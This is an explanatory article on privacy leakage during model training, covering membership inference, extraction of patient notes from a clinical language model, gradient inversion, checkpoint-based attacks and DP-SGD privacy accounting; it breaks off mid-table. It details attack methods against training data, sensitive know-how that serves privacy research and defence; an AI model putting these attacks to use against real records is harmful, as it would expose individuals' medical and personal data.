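# Monitoring privacy risk while a model trains: how information about individual records leaks across gradient updates

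## What a training run exposes, and to whom

Machine-learning models learn from records such as photographs, messages, bank transactions and patients' notes. Both the trained model and the intermediate versions produced during training can reveal some of what those records contained. Research on training-data privacy studies how much an outsider can learn about a single record from these models, and how a developer can limit it. Much of that research examines only the finished model. But training consists of thousands of small updates, each using particular records, so a record's exposure depends on the whole sequence of updates and on how much of it someone can see.

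In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices, going through the notes three times. They then prompted the model with details that an appointment reminder might carry: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the provider and the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the output contained at least one run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) copied exactly from that patient's notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, although the prompt described only one visit.

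Some of the copying was harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as section headings. But the outputs also disclosed diagnoses. Among outputs that mentioned HIV, the model separated patients with the diagnosis from patients without it with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.32 higher than for a control group of similar patients whose notes were not used in training. The set-up leaned towards the worst case because nobody had removed names from the notes and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

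### One note, one update

Take one of those notes and follow it into the run. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers; write θ(t) for their values after t updates. At each step the training program draws a batch of records. When the note is in the batch, the program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the note's text badly, and works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that loss. The result is the note's per-example gradient. It fixes the direction in which this record alone would push the parameters at this step. The program averages the gradients of the whole batch and moves the parameters a little way:

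θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (average gradient of the batch at θ(t))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards lower loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) writes the rule with a sum instead of the average, which only rescales η.

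In a batch of 128 records, the note supplies one 128th of the average gradient, but its influence can still be distinctive. The gradient from a routine blood-pressure check resembles those from thousands of other visits, so the update points in much the same direction with or without it. A record of a rare disease may push the parameters in a direction that nothing else in the batch does, and averaging shrinks that push without removing it. The note also affects later steps, because without it θ(t+1) would be slightly different, and the program would compute every later gradient, for every other record, at slightly different parameters. The note's own gradient will also be different in the second pass, because the parameters have changed.

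The training trajectory is the full sequence of parameters, from θ(0) to θ(T) after the last update. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point on the trajectory.

### Membership inference and extraction

Membership inference means deciding, from one or more versions of a model, whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and learns only whether it was included. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included is enough to harm them.

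Carlini and colleagues define the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. Most attacks compute a score and answer "member" if it passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, since models tend to have lower loss on records they trained on. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. The attack's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks this advantage through training.

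An attack's average accuracy is a poor guide to its danger. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach and the second is useless. Real attacks show the same problem. On an image classifier, the simple loss attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it was most confident were members.

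Base rates make this worse. Suppose a model trained on the records of 10,000 people in a region of one million. An attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% has an advantage of 0.40. It would correctly name 5,000 people and wrongly name 99,000, so fewer than one in twenty of the people on its list would be members. An attack with rates of 5% and 0.01% has an advantage of only about 0.05, but it would name 500 people correctly and 99 wrongly. The second list would be more useful to a blackmailer, because more than four in five of the people on it would be members. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the true positive rate at very low false positive rates, 0.1% or less.

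Extraction means getting a model to output a training record, or part of one, as the family-practice model did. A record can be vulnerable to membership inference without being extractable, so testing for one risk reveals little about the other. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known membership attacks on a language model with 140 million parameters. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were members. None was extractable in practice. Even for the easiest, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. In a clinical setting, Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found limited but measurable membership leakage in Llemr, a model that answers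 questions about health records.

### What differential privacy promises

Both attacks are particular methods, and a cleverer one may come along. Differential privacy is a guarantee against all of them at once. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, which D has and D′ lacks or the other way round. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outcomes,

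Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Developers usually obtain this guarantee with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every step.

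Ignoring δ, ε = 1 means that taking part changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). An attacker who starts at 50–50 on whether the patient's note was in the data can end up at most 73% sure. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) gives the general formula, 1/(1 + e^−ε). An attacker who starts at 1% can reach about 2.7%. The definition also limits the true positive rate to at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and again ignoring δ, no attack can correctly identify more than about 0.27% of members.

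The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the attacker who started at 1% could in principle reach 97%. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that the literature recommends ε below 1, but practitioners often use higher values. They do so because a lower ε reduces accuracy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Private training reached about 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to pass 80%, while training without privacy exceeds 99%.

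The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The family practices' patients had 14 notes each on average. If the guarantee covers single notes at ε = 1 and δ = 0, it weakens to ε = 14 for a patient with 14 notes, which is almost no guarantee.

### Four observers

The word "outcome" in the definition means whatever the observer sees. Modi and colleagues point out that for a training run this could be the whole sequence of models, the last model alone, or only the last model's answers. The same run can therefore have a different ε for each observer.

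Such observers exist because some developers publish more than a model's final weights (its parameters), though many publish only those. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of language models, comes with every stage and checkpoint of training. Researchers routinely study such material. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, uses about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, including members of the older Pythia family. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states and the order of the training data, so anyone can regenerate the data used at any step. Releasing all this is good scientific practice when the training text is public, but if the text were patients' notes, an attacker could use the release to work out where in the run to look.

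Federated learning exposes even more. Many devices train a shared model, and each computes an update on its own data and sends only the update to a central server. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives Google's Gboard keyboard as an example. The server has access to the model in every round, although cryptography can restrict it to the sum of many devices' updates.

| Observer | What the observer sees | A real instance |
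|---|---|---|
| Queries the finished model | Its outputs | The prompting attack that Ronaghi and colleagues ran |
| Holds the finished model's weights | θ(T) | A developer who builds on Qwen3.5-9B |
| Sees several checkpoints or released versions | θ(t) for some values of t | Anyone who downloads the training states of *SwaFlow* |
| Sees every update | θ(t) for all t | The server that coordinates Gboard's training |

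Access grows down the table, and an observer in any row can work out what the rows above it reveal. An upper bound on leakage to someone who sees every update therefore holds for all four observers, and all four can use an attack that needs only queries. Neither inference holds in reverse. Some attackers fall between rows, such as the one Chen and colleagues study, who can only query the model but can query successive checkpoints. Others can also interfere with training. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes tests in which someone who sees only the final model is still allowed to tamper with the inputs during training.

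A developer has some say in which row applies. Keeping the checkpoints private, for instance, removes an observer at no cost in accuracy.

### Bounds, estimates and attacks

Published figures for ε come from different kinds of evidence. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) gives values of 8, 6.0 and 2.1 for a single set-up, fine-tuning Google's language model Gemma 2 on a set of chat dialogues with DP-SGD.

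The 8 is an upper bound on privacy loss, proved using composition, the rules for adding up the loss from several steps. It holds even against an observer who sees every intermediate model. No attack can exceed it if the software does what the proof assumes.

The 6.0 is an estimate for an observer who sees only the final model. Steinke and colleagues calculate it exactly, but for a hypothetical model whose loss is linear in its parameters, which makes every record's gradient constant. In real networks, gradients change during training. The estimate stayed above what attacks achieved in their realistic tests, but they also constructed artificial cases in which it was too low.

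The 2.1 is a lower bound on ε demonstrated by an attack. Because ε and δ limit how high an attack's true positive rate can be at a given false positive rate, the rates an attack achieves imply that ε is at least ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate). A true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% would show that ε is at least about 3. Researchers measure these rates on a limited number of trials, so the bound holds only with a stated confidence, and careless statistics can inflate it. Some published audits chose the threshold that gave the best result on the same scores they reported. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applied a valid method to one such bound, which reduced it by 74% where the theoretical ε was 1 and by 12% where it was 10.

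The true ε for the final Gemma 2 model therefore lies between 2.1 and 8. The estimate of 6.0 is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't narrow the range.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the hospital histories of 228,508 patients and tried to make it reveal depression diagnoses. They prompted it with the shortest opening stretch of a history that singled out one patient. At the checkpoint that predicted unseen patients best, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients outside the training data, so the attack found no evidence of memorization. They also trained a twin model after attaching a random label, A or B, to each patient's history. The twin recovered the labels of training patients slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.549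 against 0.500 for other patients. It must have memorized a little, because nothing in a medical history predicts a random label. Stibbe and colleagues say that their null result on depression does not rule out memorization.

Failing to find a violation at 95% confidence differs from being 95% confident that there is none, because a weak attack will fail against almost anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) therefore seems too generous in stating that when an auditor fails to refute a privacy guarantee, programmers can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the software meets it. Modi and colleagues run into this problem with their own defence, which discards suspicious records during training. It cut the leakage that a wide range of attacks could demonstrate to almost zero, but the proved upper bound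 did not change. They accept that either the true ε is lower than theory predicts or the attacks miss some leakage.

After training, a developer can run such attacks on the finished model to find which records they can expose at that point. Chen and colleagues call this check a snapshot. It cannot show which updates caused the exposure, or whether a checkpoint that somebody already holds exposes more.

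## Why the sequence of updates reveals more than the final model

The argument that people who hold earlier checkpoints can learn more than the finished model exposes has four premises:

1. The training program computes every update from particular records, so each update carries information about those records.
2. The final model is one element of the training trajectory, so someone who sees the whole trajectory can do at least as well as someone who sees only the final model.
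3. Often, that person can do strictly better.
4. Some real observers see more than the final model.

If all four premises hold, a developer who tests only the final model will underestimate what some people can learn. The "at least as well" premise is true by logic, while the other three depend on the model, the data and who has access.

### What one record's gradient contains

Most of a neural network's parameters sit in linear layers. In its simplest form, a linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b:

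u = w · x + b

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, write out the gradients for a network of such layers. The training program first works out an error signal e, which measures how fast the loss would change if u changed. It then multiplies the layer's input by that number:

gradient for w = e · x

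The error signal e can change the length and sign of the input x, but not the proportions between its entries. Anyone who sees one record's gradient can therefore work out the direction of x, except for its sign. The gradient for b is e itself, which makes it possible to recover the sign and length as well. In the network's first layer, x is the record, while in later layers it is the previous layer's output, a processed version of the record.

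Suppose a model sorts patients' notes by counting three words: "cough", "fracture" and "HIV". A note with the counts (2, 0, 1) and an error signal of 0.4 has the gradient (0.8, 0, 0.4). The gradient has the same 2 : 0 : 1 proportions as the counts, so anyone who sees it can tell which of the three words the note contains and in what proportion.

If the batch also contains a second note, with counts (1, 1, 0) and an error signal of −0.6, that note's gradient is (−0.6, −0.6, 0), and the average of the two gradients is (0.1, −0.3, 0.2). This average isn't proportional to either note's counts. But the weight for "HIV" still changed, which could only happen if some note in the batch contained the word. Averaging hides features that records share much better than features unique to one record.

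Language models have a separate row of parameters for each token in their vocabulary. A batch produces gradients only in the rows for the tokens it contains, so those rows can reveal which tokens were in the batch. Developers can prevent this leak by freezing the rows (leaving them unchanged during training), but the other layers still produce gradients.

### How far averaging protects records

Gradient inversion is an attempt to reconstruct training data from a gradient. The attacker searches for data that would have produced the gradient they observed. This works best on images, because the attacker can improve a guess gradually by making tiny changes to pixel values. Text is harder because one word can't be changed gradually into another, and the attacker may recover the right words in the wrong order.

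These attacks suit federated learning because the server receives updates from individual devices. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes two common practices that make them harder for a server that follows the training protocol. Large batches combine many records into one average gradient. Devices also usually take several training steps before sending an update, so the server receives the sum of many gradients, each computed at slightly different parameters.

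Work on language models suggests that this protection is weaker than people had assumed. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) attacked the federated fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, two older families of language models often adapted to classify text. At best, their attack recovered 92.9% of the private training text. Earlier attacks on text had relied on favourable conditions, such as knowing the exact length of every text. They had also needed the device to switch off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training and so adds noise to the gradients. The new attack required neither condition and still improved on the best earlier recovery rate by up to 48.5%. It remained effective on batches of up to 128 texts and against two defences, adding noise to the gradients and deleting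 the smallest ones.

The 92.9% is the best result across several settings, and it comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones. The attacker also sees the update from a single device. An attacker who downloads two checkpoints of a large language model has a much harder task, because thousands of updates may separate them, each averaged over a large batch.

A dishonest server can alter the model it sends out so that the updates it gets back reveal more. Wang and Li discuss one such attack, SEER, which can recover an image from a batch of 512. They argue that such attacks aren't a serious threat in practice, because either a device can detect the alterations by checking the model before training on it, or the attack needs conditions that are rare in real systems. SEER, for example, depends on a kind of normalization layer that federated systems tend to avoid, and on devices taking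 only one training step at a time.

That is a reasonable case against dishonest servers, but it doesn't apply to the attack by Feng and colleagues, which works on honest updates. It also concerns reconstruction. In membership inference, the attacker already has the record, can calculate its gradient, and only needs to find out whether that gradient contributed to the update. A batch large enough to prevent reconstruction may not be large enough to prevent membership inference.

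### What a running mean gives away

An attacker who has every checkpoint can ignore all but the last, so their best attack is never worse than the best attack on the final model alone. A particular attack can still do worse if it combines the checkpoints badly. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two attacks on a series of models trained on shopping records. The attack that compared only the first and last models did better than the one that compared every neighbouring pair.

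An example simpler than a neural network makes it easier to see whether the trajectory gives an attacker a real advantage. Suppose records arrive in ten batches of ten, and after each batch somebody publishes the mean of all the records so far. The records are single numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One unusual record, the target, has the value 5 and may or may not be in the fifth batch. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) work out how well an attacker can tell whether the target was included.

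An attacker who has the published means after batches 4 and 5 can undo the averaging:

mean of batch 5 = 5 × (mean after batch 5) − 4 × (mean after batch 4)

The target is now one record among ten, rather than one among a hundred as in the final mean, where its effect is ten times smaller. But a mean of more records also varies less by chance, so the attacker's disadvantage in using the final mean is less than tenfold. It is therefore more useful to measure the shift in standard errors. A standard error is the typical chance variation of a mean, which equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records.

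| | Mean of the target's batch | Final mean |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the mean | 10 | 100 |
| Shift that the target causes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Shift in standard errors | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | about 22% | about 3% |

The shift is 5/√10 standard errors in the batch mean and 5/√100 in the final mean. Their ratio is the square root of the number of batches, which is about 3.2 here and would be 10 with 100 batches. Every later batch makes the target harder to find in the final mean but doesn't change the two means the attacker saved.

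The target in this example is an outlier, but ordinary records are also at risk when they have many features. Jagielski and colleagues prove this for an attacker who sees two successive means. For example, a dataset might hold a million records with 10,000 features each, with the last ten records added after the first mean was released. Under their bounds, no attack that uses only the second mean can be right more than about 64% of the time, while an attack that uses both means is right more than 99.9% of the time for almost any record.

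### The isolation property

Michel and colleagues also ask whether the other published means would help the attacker. They compute the ratio between the probability of the whole published sequence if the target was in batch 5 and its probability if the target was not. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no test with the same false positive rate detects the target more often than one based on this ratio.

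The probability of the sequence is the product, over all batches, of the probability of each new mean given the previous one. The factors for batches 1 to 4 are the same in both cases because the target has not arrived yet. The factors for batches 6 to 10 are also the same, because the previous mean already contains any effect the target had and the new batch adds no information about it. These factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving only the factor for the step from the fourth mean to the fifth.

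Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. The means immediately before and after the target's arrival contain all the evidence about it, so its exposure doesn't depend on when it arrived or how many batches followed. Changes in the data at other times don't affect its exposure either, but the attacker needs to know what typical records looked like in the target's batch.

The attacker also needs to know which batch to check. Otherwise they have to check all ten, and each check could raise a false alarm. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, they have to hold each batch to about 0.1%. In the running example, this cuts the true positive rate from 22% to about 6%, which is still roughly twice what the final mean allows. Attackers sometimes know the timing. Michel and colleagues give the examples of a subscription date and a round of federated learning.

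### From means to gradients

In gradient descent, an attacker who has two consecutive checkpoints and knows the learning rate can subtract one from the other and recover the average gradient, just as they could recover the batch mean.

Michel and colleagues build a test from this by assuming that average gradients follow a bell curve. The attacker estimates the update that a typical batch would have produced and subtracts it from the real one. The attacker then measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the target record's gradient, giving less weight to directions in which gradients vary widely. If the assumption is wrong, the attack becomes weaker, but an auditor can still trust the measured error rates.

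The most exposed records are those whose gradients lie furthest from the average, relative to the usual spread. In linear regression, this distance depends on the same two quantities as before, the error and the input. Once the model fits the data well, a record stands out if the model predicts it badly and its features are unusual. Both are likely to be true of the patient with a rare disease.

The isolation property carries over to gradient descent, and to DP-SGD as well, though the added noise makes the attack weaker. But it holds only under conditions that many real training runs don't meet:

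- **The record takes part in only one update.** Most runs use each record several times. For the running mean, Michel and colleagues show that an attacker who knows all the occasions can simply add up the evidence from each. Repetition therefore breaks the isolation property without protecting the record.
- **Each update depends only on the current parameters and the current batch.** Many training programs use momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into every update. The target's gradient then affects several updates instead of one.
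- **The attacker has the checkpoint from just before the update.** If the nearest earlier checkpoint is 500 steps back, subtraction gives the sum of 500 updates.

When these conditions fail, the trajectory is still at least as informative as the final model. But an attacker can no longer expect to find all the evidence in one pair of checkpoints, and the theory no longer gives the size of the advantage.

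### A test on DP-SGD

Michel and colleagues then tried the attack on a single linear layer trained with DP-SGD, at ε = 8, to classify images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They split 2,500 training steps into 2, 5 or 10 phases, gave each phase its own share of the images, and released the model at the end of each phase. From 1,000 candidates, they chose the image with the most unusual gradient as the target. They ran 1,900 trials, each using a coin flip to decide whether the target went into one chosen phase, and converted the attacks' error rates into lower bounds on ε with 98% confidence.

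With five releases, the results were as follows.

| What the attacker uses | AUC | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters before and after the target's phase | 0.623 | 0.49 |
| Parameters of all releases, without knowing the phase | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| The target's loss before and after its phase | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| The final model only | 0.509 | 0.00 |

As the number of releases grew, only the attack that used the parameters around a known phase had a bound that stayed above zero.

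The gap between 0.49 and 0.00 overstates how much the earlier releases contributed. Carlini and colleagues' final-model attack uses only the model's outputs, whereas the strongest attack also uses the parameters. It is fairer to compare the final-model attack with the one that uses the target's loss before and after its phase, which also needs only outputs and reached 0.10. A second release does help, but most of the gap appeared only when the attacker could also see the parameters.

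Dilution by later training cannot explain the zero either, because in this test the target went into the last of the five phases and the final model was released immediately afterward. The final-model attacker had no earlier version to compare with the final model.

The strongest attack gave much higher bounds when the target entered in a later phase. Michel and colleagues attribute this to the average gradient shrinking as the model improves, which makes a single unusual gradient easier to see. The 0.49 bound comes from the last phase, so it is close to the best the attack could do. In a simpler test on linear regression, the attack worked about equally well at all times. How to pick the best moment in advance is an open question. Knowing the phase mattered less than the timing itself. It raised the bound from 0.41 to 0.49 at ε = 8 but made no real difference at ε = 4, where the bound was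 0.31 without that knowledge and 0.30 with it.

The set-up also broke the conditions for isolation, because with five phases there were 500 steps between releases. Michel and colleagues treated each phase as one large step. In a separate experiment, they released the model after every update. Without privacy noise, the attack then separated members from non-members with an AUC close to 1.0. An attack that compared only the target's losses on the first and last models reached about 0.80. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the AUC fell to 0.60 for the main attack and 0.51 to 0.53 for the loss-based attacks.

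Even 0.49 is about a sixteenth of the proved bound of 8. The experiment shows that these attackers could do more with the sequence than with the final model, but not how much either one actually leaks. The 0.00 means only that one attack failed.

### Successive versions of a product

An attacker may benefit from earlier versions without seeing any parameters. Companies regularly update deployed models with new data, and anyone who can query the model before and after an update can compare the answers. Jagielski and colleagues study this situation. Their attacker calculates a record's loss on the old and new versions, then takes the difference or ratio of the two losses.

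Why this works is easiest to see in a model that only estimates a mean, with squared distance as its loss. One gradient step on a record multiplies that record's loss by exactly (1 − 2η)², where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the loss falls to 64% of its previous value. A record not used in the update would almost never show exactly that ratio. In a real network the pattern is less precise, but a record's loss still tends to fall more if the update used it.

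Jagielski and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 images of clothing, then updated it with 10 new ones. Using only the updated model, the best attack could tell whether an image was in the update with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With both the original and updated models, accuracy rose to 79%. The advantage shrank as the updates grew, and with 320 new images accuracy was 70%. To help set the threshold, the attacker had a mixed set of records, knowing that half were members. Across all four datasets, which included film reviews and shopping records, attacks using both versions of the model did better than attacks using one.

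The comparison can also reveal when a record was added to the training data. After an image classifier had been updated eight times, the attack correctly identified whether an image had been used and, if so, in which update, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In a medical dataset, the date a patient's record was added could reveal when they fell ill.

Updates are riskier when the new data is unlike the old. In one test, the old data contained aeroplanes and cats, and the new data contained cars and birds. As the shift became more abrupt, the attack's accuracy rose from 56% to 69%. When the new data was similar to the old, with trucks in place of cars and dogs in place of cats, accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. An update seems to reveal more of the new records when the model has to change a lot to fit a few of them.

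Leakage also depends on how the developer updates the model. For small updates, retraining on all the data, old and new, usually leaked less than training on the new records alone. For large updates it tended to leak more, and the update size at which this changed differed between datasets.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that an earlier version of the model can add nothing to an attacker's accuracy. This happens when the attacker learns only whether each version classifies a record correctly, and two mild assumptions hold. The first is that the old version does equally well on the update's records and on other records, since it has seen neither. The second is that the update helps its own records more than others, whether or not the old version got them right. The most accurate strategy is then to answer "member" whenever the new version is right, regardless of the old version's result.

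This result covers only average accuracy. Even right-or-wrong answers from an old version can make an attack more dangerous at a low false positive rate. In a hypothetical test on 100 records from the update and 100 others, the old version is right on 80 in each group. The new version is right on 89 of the update's records, including 10 that the old version got wrong. It is right on 81 of the others, including 3 that the old version got wrong. An attacker can tell the two groups apart with at most 54% accuracy, with or without the old version. But an attacker who wants a short, reliable list of the update's records can include only those that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. That list has 10 correct records and 3 wrong ones. With the new version alone, the attacker's list would have about 9 wrong records for every 10 correct ones.

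### Who has more than the final model

The server in federated learning is the clearest example of an observer who sees the sequence of updates, but the participants see much of it too. In the most common scheme, as Mazzone and colleagues describe it, the server averages the devices' models in every round and sends back the result, which any participant can keep. Users of ordinary products can also receive successive models. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a news recommender may need daily updates, and that some companies send each new model to users' phones.

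Some of these people see every round but only part of the model. Mazzone and colleagues found that membership inference works best on a network's later layers, while reconstruction depends mainly on the early ones. A developer can therefore encrypt only the layers that matter most. In one of their tests, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8.

Most outsiders see only the final model, so the argument's last premise is false for them. An attack that needs two checkpoints is no threat to a developer who has released only one. The argument would still apply if outsiders could reconstruct the missing training history from the final model, and one kind of attack appears to do this.

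*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of simple loss attacks, which is that many non-members have losses as low as those of members by the end of training. Their loss histories still differ. A non-member with a low loss is usually an easy example that the model handled well early on, while a member may be a hard one that the model learned gradually. In the paper's data, the model settled on its final answer after about 26 passes on average for such non-members and about 35 for such members.

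An outsider can't see that history, so Liu and colleagues imitate it. They train a new model to copy the final model's answers, a technique called distillation, and save the copy after each training pass. The target record's losses on the saved copies form a distilled loss trajectory. A classifier uses this trajectory and the record's loss on the original model to decide whether the record was in the original model's training data.

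On a set of small photographs, Liu and colleagues' attack had a true positive rate of 5.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The best of five simpler attacks reached 0.6%. Carlini and colleagues' attack reached 5.0% on the same model, but it needed 256 additional models. Liu and colleagues' attack needs far less training, but it needs plenty of similar data. With 20,000 images for distillation instead of 220,000, its true positive rate fell to 1.8%.

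The attacker makes every distilled copy from the final model's answers, other data and random numbers. If the other data has no connection to whether the target was a member, the copies cannot contain any information about its membership that the final model lacks. The same logic makes the whole trajectory at least as useful as its last element. Distillation can bring out information that a simpler attack would miss, but this does not show that the final model contains its own training history.

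The results fit this explanation. With the distilled trajectory alone, the true positive rate was 1.7%. It rose to 5.3% only when the classifier also had the record's loss on the original model, so the distilled copies had lost some of the information in the original. Distilled trajectories also differ from real ones. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on a stand-in model whose real trajectory they knew. When they trained it on that real trajectory instead of a distilled one, its true positive rate on the target model fell from 5.3% to 2.8%, because it had learned patterns that the distilled trajectories did not share.

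None of these figures measures how much the target model's real checkpoints would have added. For the running mean, seeing the intermediate values raised the true positive rate from 3% to 22%, and no processing of the final mean could have closed that gap. A developer who keeps the checkpoints private can therefore withhold information that outsiders cannot reconstruct. That protection ends if someone obtains a copy, and it doesn't protect against people who already have one.

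## Adding up privacy loss step by step

The developer can't always prevent an observer from seeing every update, as the server does in federated learning. But training with DP-SGD limits how much each update reveals about any one record. Because this limit applies at every step, the developer can add up the privacy loss from each step and prove a bound for the whole run that holds for any observer.

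### Clipping and noise

As Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) set it out in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, each step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Compute the per-example gradient g of every record in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ is above a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction, so that g becomes g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
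4. Draw random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σC, and add it to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as in ordinary gradient descent.

Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide a contribution of unlimited size. A record of a rare disease might have a gradient fifty times as long as a routine check-up's, but after clipping, neither record can change the sum of gradients by more than the clipping threshold C.

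The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to C, the most one record can contribute to the summed gradient. With σ = 10, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 10C. The noise added to the sum doesn't grow with the batch, so averaging over 1,000 records reduces it to C/100. Larger batches therefore make private training more accurate.

### Why the losses of successive steps add

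Suppose an observer sees some outcome of a training step, such as a particular noisy update. The privacy loss of that outcome is

loss = ln( Pr[outcome with the record] / Pr[outcome without the record] )

A loss of 0 means the outcome is equally likely with or without the record, so it reveals nothing about the record. Seeing an outcome with a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the odds that the record was there, and a negative loss lowers them. The noise determines which outcome occurs, so the loss is random too. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) link this loss to differential privacy. If the loss stays between −ε and ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

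Now take two steps. The probability of seeing the updates u₁ and u₂ is the probability of u₁ times the probability of u₂ given u₁. That is true both with the record and without it, so the ratio for the pair is the product of two ratios. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss(u₁ and u₂) = loss(u₁) + loss(u₂ given u₁)

The same holds for any number of steps. The record's indirect effect on later gradients adds nothing to the total privacy loss, because an observer who sees every update already knows the parameters used to compute those gradients.

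The worst case for one step is a record in the batch whose clipped gradient has length C. The record moves the sum by C in the direction of that gradient, where the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the shift is 1/σ standard deviations. The privacy loss then follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1/(2σ²) and a standard deviation of 1/σ.

With σ = 10, the privacy loss per step has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss is negative in about 48% of steps, and much of it therefore cancels out over a long run. Over T steps, the mean of the total loss grows in proportion to T, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √T.

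### A worked budget

The simplest composition rule sums ε and δ separately over all steps. It is always valid, but it doesn't account for the way privacy losses at different steps partly cancel out. One step with σ = 10 has an ε of about 0.48 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so for 100 such steps the rule gives ε ≈ 48 and δ = 0.001.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) gives a much lower total. It limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss with one number, ρ. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order λ between the outcomes with and without the record must be at most ρλ, for every λ ≥ 1. This divergence is a kind of average of the privacy loss. At λ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and higher orders give more weight to large losses. A step with Gaussian noise has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the values of ρ for successive steps add up. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition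 in Differential Privacy*, restate the formula for converting the total back to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With σ = 10, each step adds 1/(2 · 10²) = 0.005 to ρ. After 100 steps, ρ is 0.5, and since ln(1/10⁻⁵) is about 11.5, ε is 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 11.5), or about 5.3. After 400 steps, ρ is 2 and ε is about 11.6, slightly more than double its value at 100 steps.

| Steps | Total ρ | Standard deviation of the loss | ε from the formula | Exact ε | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
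|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1.3% |
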